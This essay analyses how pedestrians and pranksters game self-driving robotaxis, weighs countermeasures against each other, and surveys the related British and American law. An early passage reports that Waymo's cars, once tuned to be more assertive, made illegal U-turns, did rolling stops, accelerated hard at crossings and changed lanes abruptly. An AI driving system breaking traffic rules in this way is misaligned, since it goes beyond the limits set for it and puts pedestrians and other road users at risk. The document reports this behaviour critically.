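Waymo has made its cars bolder without adopting a random threat. Chris Ludwick, a senior product director, told the Wall Street Journal (*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025) that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive". He said Waymo had needed this to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic, because cars that are too passive become disruptive.

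Passengers noticed that Waymo's cars hesitated less, passed obstacles more closely and overtook more quickly, according to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025). One San Francisco resident used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because she had once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She told the Wall Street Journal that the cars now manoeuvred as well as an Uber driver, or perhaps better.

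The change also had drawbacks. electrive lists illegal U-turns, hard acceleration at pedestrian crossings and "California stops", in which a car slows at a stop sign without stopping. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) adds abrupt lane changes. A pedestrian told the Wall Street Journal he was surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front.

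That car still yielded but ended its wait sooner, which shortens the delay for passengers without reducing the pedestrian's advantage. The attacks in San Francisco in January and May 2026 came after the change, and the cars still did not move while someone stood close to them. Assertive driving probably helps most against other drivers, such as those Google's car met at a four-way stop in 2009.

It may also prevent some crashes. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Goodall in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall thought their habits of stopping and staying stopped at intersections were a likely cause. A car that pulls away when other drivers expect it to is easier to drive behind. But the news reports on Waymo give no crash rates from before and after the change, so they cannot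 show whether the new style is safer overall.

Someone also has to decide how much risk a car may take to save time. Reed and colleagues propose that public bodies, advised by citizens, define the goals that the software must optimise. Companies could still give their cars different driving styles, but they could not decide alone how to balance pedestrians' safety against travel time.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

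A car can also resist gaming without frightening anyone if triggering its rule delays it less. The person in the opening example could hold a car indefinitely because the rule allowed only two actions, driving on and stopping.

A better rule would let the car pass slowly. At 8 km/h, with the same response time and braking as before, it would stop in a little under a second. Someone running at 4.6 m/s, the top speed among jaywalkers in the IEEE review, would cover 4.3 metres in that time. The car could pass a person standing four and a half metres from its path and, if that person ran out, still stop before they reached it. Driving 20 metres at this speed instead of at 40 km/h would add about seven seconds to the trip, plus the time needed to slow down and speed up again.

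A company could publish this rule without giving pranksters much advantage. A prankster who knew it could delay each car by several seconds but could not trap one. But the rule depends on sensors that detect sudden movement immediately, and it would not suit a place where a parked van might hide a second person.

Stronger braking reduces the gain from cutting in because it shortens the gap that RSS requires, leaving another driver less room. It also makes the car safer, although harsh braking is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous if the vehicle behind is too close.

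### Creeping forward

Creeping helps when a person in front of the car may not realise that it is waiting to move. At 0.5 m/s, the car needs only about 28 centimetres to stop, so it can make this clear and still halt well before contact.

When the car creeps forward, people chatting in the road will usually step aside, but someone determined to block it has no reason to move if they know it always stops short. Creeping therefore helps distinguish inattentive people from determined ones, but it can also do harm. A frail person may fall while hurrying out of the way, and people helping a casualty should not have to deal with an approaching car as well.

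### Telling a crossing from a blockade

A person walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 2.5 seconds, and someone moving at a third of that speed takes 7.5 seconds. A person who has been in front of the car for 30 seconds is almost certainly not just crossing. They may be blocking it deliberately, but they may also be injured, confused or arguing with a friend.

Even a good classifier would often flag innocent people, because blockades are rare. Suppose one in 200 people who linger in front of a car is blocking it, and the software judges 95% of each group correctly. Out of 10,000 people, it would flag about 48 of the 50 blockers and 498 of the 9,950 others, so roughly nine in ten of those flagged would be innocent. The car's response must therefore be harmless to them. It could call for help or look for another route, but it couldn't drive at them or spray them with water.

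Software could also look for signs of a person's intention. Camara and Fox list 74 features that might help predict the outcome of a crossing, including head movements, hand gestures and age, though many were still hard for cameras to recognise in 2022. Using some of them would also raise questions of discrimination. In his response to the Law Commissions, Fox reported early signs that older people may be more assertive because they expect drivers to give way. A car that used this finding would treat older and younger people differently for the same behaviour. The University of York pointed to a German ethics commission's principle that cars should not base decisions on personal features such as age or gender.

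A person's past behaviour is fairer evidence than their appearance. A car could respond differently to someone who has stepped in front of it five times in ten minutes. To recognise that person across its whole fleet, the company would have to store data about people who never agreed to use its service.

### Other routes, sounds and remote help

A blocked car can reverse or turn round if it has room, but it is better to avoid places where it is likely to be blocked. Respondents to the Law Commissions suggested using traffic alerts to keep cars away from demonstrations and football crowds, much as Waymo already does with parades.

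But rerouting also creates a rule that people can exploit. If cars avoid any street where people have blocked them, residents who dislike robotaxis can keep them off their street by blocking a few. The company could limit this by ending each diversion after an hour or so, so that residents would have to block cars again to renew it.

Horns and spoken messages cost little and rarely hurt anyone. The infrastructure company Amey compared them with the warning from a reversing lorry. They help people who have not noticed the car, unless those people are deaf. A group that has surrounded a car for fun may enjoy the noise. The law firm Weightmans proposed that the car also start recording before it moves. A camera may deter someone who fears being identified, if they could realistically face consequences.

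Remote staff can usually tell from the video whether someone is hurt or playing a prank, a judgement the planner can't make. They can also talk to the people outside and call the police. But Waymo has so few of them on duty that a coordinated group could occupy them all. If staff could also drive the car towards people, the threat would come from a person with a delayed and partial view of the scene instead of being decided by a random draw.

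### Comparing the measures

No published trial compares these measures with one another, so the ratings below are judgements based on the evidence and calculations above.

| Measure | Safety | Predictability | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yielding | High, though vehicles behind may hit the car | High | Low |
| Random refusal backed by a real collision | Unacceptable | Low; people know only the odds | High against people in the road, low against people beside it |
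| Random close approach | Fair at walking pace, poor at higher speeds | Low | Moderate, until people learn to trust the brakes |
| More assertive driving | Uncertain | Low at first, better once people adjust | Moderate against drivers, low against someone in front |
| Passing slowly instead of stopping | High where the view is clear | High | High against people beside the road |
| Creeping and stopping short | Fairly high at very low speed | High | Low against determined people |
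| Recognising a blockade | High if the response is harmless | Moderate | Moderate |
| Rerouting | High | Moderate | Moderate; people may use it to divert cars |
| Horn and voice | High | High | Low |
| Remote staff | High if they only advise and call for help | Moderate | Moderate, while enough staff are free |

The best combination of measures depends on where the person stands. If the person is beside the road, the car can remove most of the advantage of knowing its rule by passing slowly, even if the company publishes every number. If the person is in front of the car, the company can shorten the blockade by speaking to them, reversing the car where there is room, and sending help. If friends also block the car from behind and the person is willing to stay, no acceptable measure will free the car until somebody persuades them to leave or removes them.

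## Who gains, who loses, and what can the law do?

Removing people who surround a robotaxi is a job for the police. Most gaming is milder, and some of the people who save time by it have a good claim to that time.

### How much time changes hands

Suppose a signal holds pedestrians for 40 seconds of every 80. Someone who arrives at random waits 10 seconds on average, and can avoid the wait by walking straight out in front of cars that always yield.

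The cost to the cars depends on how many people cross. As before, suppose pedestrians arrive at random at a rate of r per second and never wait, and a car needs a clear gap of T seconds. The cars queueing behind it can use the same gap, following h seconds apart. Traffic engineers' standard formula for the greatest flow in one lane, in cars per second, is

q = r e^(−rT) / (1 − e^(−rh))

The table uses a gap of six seconds and a spacing of two.

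| Pedestrians crossing | Most cars that can pass in an hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1,800 |
| One every 20 seconds | 1,400 |
| One every 7 seconds | 880 |
| One every 2 seconds | 140 |
| One every second | 10 |

A signal that gave cars half the time would let about 900 through. On a quiet street, free crossing is better for almost everyone, since pedestrians don't wait and the first car in line waits about one second. But when more than about one person crosses every seven seconds, fewer cars get through than with the signal.

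With a pedestrian every two seconds, people on foot save a total of five hours of waiting per hour. If 600 cars an hour want to use the lane, about 460 are still queueing when the hour ends, and the last of them will wait more than three hours. Drivers would have found another route long before then, and real pedestrians would sometimes let a car through. Even so, free crossing adds far more waiting than it removes on a busy street, and little or none on a quiet one.

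### Passengers, following drivers and overconfident pedestrians

A passenger who loses five seconds at each of 20 encounters arrives 100 seconds late, which adds 11% to a 15-minute ride. Sudden stops can also make passengers uncomfortable and damage goods. Andrew Catlin raised both problems in a personal response to the Law Commissions' 2018 consultation, in which he imagined children forcing emergency stops for fun.

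The driver behind may be in more danger than the passenger. Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 40 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² because someone jumps out, and a human driver is following one second behind. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, they hit the stationary car at about 34 km/h. If the self-driving car had braked at 2 m/s², the same driver could have reacted just as late, braked at 3 m/s² and avoided a collision. Someone who forces a stop from 60 metres away therefore poses little risk to following traffic, but from 15 metres they may cause a crash without being hit themselves.

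The rear-end crashes of Google's early test cars and Goodall's figures on automated vehicles are consistent with this concern, but they are weak evidence of gaming because neither shows how often a pedestrian or another driver deliberately made the car stop.

Pedestrians can also lose if they come to expect every car to stop. Suppose someone steps out in front of a car five times a day, half the cars have human drivers, and one human driver in 1,000 is looking at a phone. That pedestrian can expect to be hit about once a year. If only a tenth of the cars had human drivers, the pedestrian could still expect to be hit about once every five and a half years.

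### Is it misuse at all?

Pedestrians have an old claim to the street. Maclean's recounts that before cars, vendors sold goods in the roadway and children played there, at modest risk from slow, noisy horses. In 1925, cars and trucks killed 7,000 children in the United States. Ontario had nearly ten traffic deaths for every 10,000 cars in 1927 and about 0.5 in 2014. North American cities responded to the deaths by building playgrounds and teaching people to look both ways. In 1923, Cincinnati voters rejected a proposal to mechanically limit cars to 40 km/h.

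On this view, pedestrians gave up the road because cars were killing them, and someone who crosses in front of a car that reliably yields is taking back some of it. Cycling UK told the Law Commissions that the road safety profession had long made the most vulnerable people responsible for avoiding dangers that others create. Sustrans, the walking and cycling charity, wanted "no creep towards preventing people from crossing roads where they wish" and opposed any duty on pedestrians to wear bright clothing or carry a phone that cars can detect. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation thought it "somewhat exaggerated" to fear that people will risk death because they "know" vehicles will stop.

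The best argument on the other side is that the delay falls on passengers, some of whom may have no other way to travel. The Disabled Persons Transport Advisory Committee, which advises the British government, told the Law Commissions that fully autonomous vehicles could give new mobility to disabled people who cannot drive. Pedestrians could hold up such a car at every corner. A pedestrian who steps out to save a few seconds may also delay a bus carrying 50 people in the same queue.

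The two sides disagree more about pedestrians crossing in front of self-driving cars than about people deliberately blocking them. Even Sustrans thought existing offences could deal with pedestrians who obstruct traffic. Hardly anyone defends trapping a frightened passenger, and a person who crosses a quiet street without waiting does little harm. The hard cases are on busy streets, where individually reasonable crossings together stop the traffic.

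### What cities could do

Millard-Ball opens his summary for the planning site Planetizen by describing a 2050 in which Manhattan is gridlocked and children play basketball on residential streets. He expects some trips in dense centres to shift to walking and cycling because cars there will be slow. Self-driving cars could still be fast on highways, where nobody walks.

He describes two ways for cities to respond. They could protect traffic speeds by removing crosswalks, fencing pedestrians off from the road and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly, or they could design streets around walking and move drop-off points to the edges of commercial districts. He told Maclean's that lawmakers might also excuse self-driving cars from liability when a pedestrian or cyclist was at fault. Some people might keep driving themselves, because pedestrians would still be afraid of human drivers.

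Fences would reduce gaming between crossings, but they would make everyone on foot walk further, including people who never took advantage of a car. They also wouldn't prevent other causes of gridlock. In another of Millard-Ball's examples, 70,000 people leave the Super Bowl and each tells their car to circle the block slowly until they arrive.

Given the figures above, a city could make a less drastic choice by keeping signals at its busiest crossings, where people take turns, and letting pedestrians cross freely on quiet streets. This would work only if most people obeyed the signals, and a robotaxi that yields to pedestrians even when it has a green light gives them less reason to.

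### Right of way and jaywalking

California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to yield to pedestrians in marked crosswalks and in unmarked ones at intersections. Pedestrians must not step suddenly into the path of a vehicle that is too close, or delay traffic unnecessarily while in a crosswalk. Someone who walks back and forth in a crosswalk to hold up robotaxis is therefore already breaking the law. Away from crosswalks, pedestrians must yield to any vehicle near enough to be an immediate hazard, but drivers must still take care not to hit them.

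Since January 2023, under California's Freedom to Walk Act, police may stop a pedestrian for jaywalking only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. Since early 2025, New York City has gone further and allowed people to cross outside a crosswalk or against the signal. Supporters of both changes argued that police had enforced the old rules unevenly, mostly against Black and Latino residents.

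The reforms mainly removed the penalty, and with it much of the legal deterrent to gaming. Neither gave pedestrians priority everywhere, and a New Yorker who crosses in the middle of a block must still yield to traffic that has the right of way. Under California's test, the more reliably a self-driving car brakes, the less danger there is and the weaker the grounds for police to stop the person who made it brake.

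New York has had little chance to see how its law works with robotaxis. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) lists New York among at least eight states where bills to expand the use of self-driving vehicles had stalled by May.

Britain has no general jaywalking offence, but several respondents to the Law Commissions wanted a similar offence for self-driving cars. The taxi company Addison Lee suggested making it a crime to impede one, and Catlin proposed a pedestrian version of careless and inconsiderate driving. Officials who manage public rights of way objected that most rural roads have no footway, so people have to walk in the road.

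### British offences

The Law Commissions listed the existing offences in their 2018 consultation. It was already a crime to obstruct free passage along a highway, to damage or tamper with a vehicle, and to interfere with vehicles or traffic signs in a dangerous way. The Commissions asked whether the law needed new offences for self-driving cars. Of the 85 respondents who addressed this, 53 said yes, 13 said no and 19 gave another answer.

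The British developer FiveAI wanted an offence of "bullying" or "gaming" automated vehicles, but acknowledged that new offences could draw public attention to the malicious acts they prohibited. The Metropolitan Police thought new offences would unnecessarily duplicate existing law. The Law Commissions concluded in 2019 that the law was "good enough for now", and worried that legislating before specific problems had appeared could make the law less clear.

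The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission kept that view in their final report of January 2022. They named standing in front of a vehicle as one form of interference and recommended only minor changes. Parliament adopted two of those changes that are relevant here.

The first extends the offence of tampering with a vehicle's mechanism to software and to equipment that lets something other than a person in the vehicle control its motion. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. It should cover someone who disables a sensor. It is less clear whether it covers someone who puts a cone on the hood, because the cone stops the car without altering anything. Someone who stands in the road does not tamper with the vehicle.

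The second is an aggravated offence in section 54 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. It builds on an older crime in England and Wales: intentionally putting something on a road, or interfering with a vehicle or traffic equipment, where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The new offence applies if this causes an authorised self-driving vehicle to commit a traffic infraction that kills or seriously injures someone else. Section 54 was still not in force in May 2026.

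The word "infraction" narrows the offence considerably. If someone's boxes make a car swerve across a solid line and kill a cyclist, the car has broken a traffic rule, so the offence could apply. But suppose a prankster jumps out, the car brakes correctly, and a motorcyclist runs into the back of it and dies. The car has probably committed no infraction, so prosecutors would have to use the older offence or manslaughter.

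London has had little chance to test any of this. Its first robotaxi service, which uses Wayve's software and the Uber app, operates under private-hire licences that require a human on board (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). A permit for driverless services has been available since May, but nobody had used it by early September. *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) examines criteria for such services, including passenger safety and congestion.

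### American law in late 2026

Some American states already have offences broad enough to cover blocking. In Arizona, anyone who "knowingly and maliciously interferes with or prevents the running or operation" of a vehicle commits a misdemeanor, according to the statute on FindLaw. The law applies to any vehicle, and prosecutors have to prove malice. California makes it a misdemeanor to wilfully and maliciously obstruct a person's free movement in a public place. That offence seems to fit the men who held passengers in place better than any traffic rule does.

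New laws have mostly addressed the companies. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to cite a self-driving car for a traffic violation, whereas before they could ticket only human drivers (KJZZ, *California will be able to cite autonomous vehicles for traffic violations*, 2026). Another law, SB 1246, penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). The fines can reach $10,000, and companies must provide stronger operator support from 2028 (International Business Times UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*). According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, violations are not crimes, and city or county lawyers would sue for the penalties.

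A bill in Congress takes the same approach. Representative Kevin Mullin has proposed national standards to keep self-driving vehicles from impeding emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

These measures give companies a reason to get stuck cars moving quickly, whatever stopped them. They could also give someone with a grudge a new way to hurt a company. A person who traps a robotaxi in front of a fire engine for half an hour may cost its owner $10,000, unless a court or the statute makes an exception.

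### Charges and video

Prosecutors have charged people for damaging robotaxis, but there appear to be no reported charges for simply standing in front of one. Damage is much easier to prove than a person's motive for standing still. In the summer of 2025, San Francisco police arrested a 45-year-old man after four documented incidents involving Waymo cars, and he faced a felony vandalism charge, according to Barmann.

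Video from the cars' cameras should help, since it can show how long a person stayed, whether they came back and what they did when asked to move, but the company controls the recording. After the attack on Sherman Watson's Waymo in May 2026, the police could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo, as owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. Watson, who had been the one in danger, could not obtain the video or start that process himself. Cameras will deter attackers less once they learn that a recording may never reach the police.

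### What the law can reach

A court can recognise blocking as deliberate when a person stands in front of a car for ten minutes, demands a passenger's phone number or returns to the same crosswalk 20 times. Existing offences cover most of this behaviour, but police do not respond quickly and passengers have no right to video of the incident.

In theory, a fine that averaged a few cents per crossing would deter pedestrians from stepping out a second early in front of a self-driving car. To someone who values time at $20 an hour, the five seconds saved are worth about 2.8 cents. A $50 fine would cancel that gain if it followed one early crossing in 1,800. Police officers on foot would rarely catch that many, but thousands of cars with cameras easily could.

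The cameras would record a pedestrian stepping into the road, but not why. The pedestrian could be exploiting the car, misjudging its speed or hurrying after a child. A law that punished all three would bring back strict jaywalking enforcement by machine, a few years after California and New York decided that such enforcement by police was unfair.

The loss of privacy would also be large. If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars passed 200 people an hour for ten hours a day, the fleet would film people six million times daily to catch a handful of offenders. Passengers are already uneasy about how companies use what their cars detect. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes how the company disabled a car and alerted the police about two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it.

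A narrower rule would better protect privacy. Companies could keep street video only when someone has blocked a car for more than a minute or a passenger has called for help, and delete the rest within days. A court could then order them to release the recording to the police or the passenger, whether or not the company wanted to press charges.
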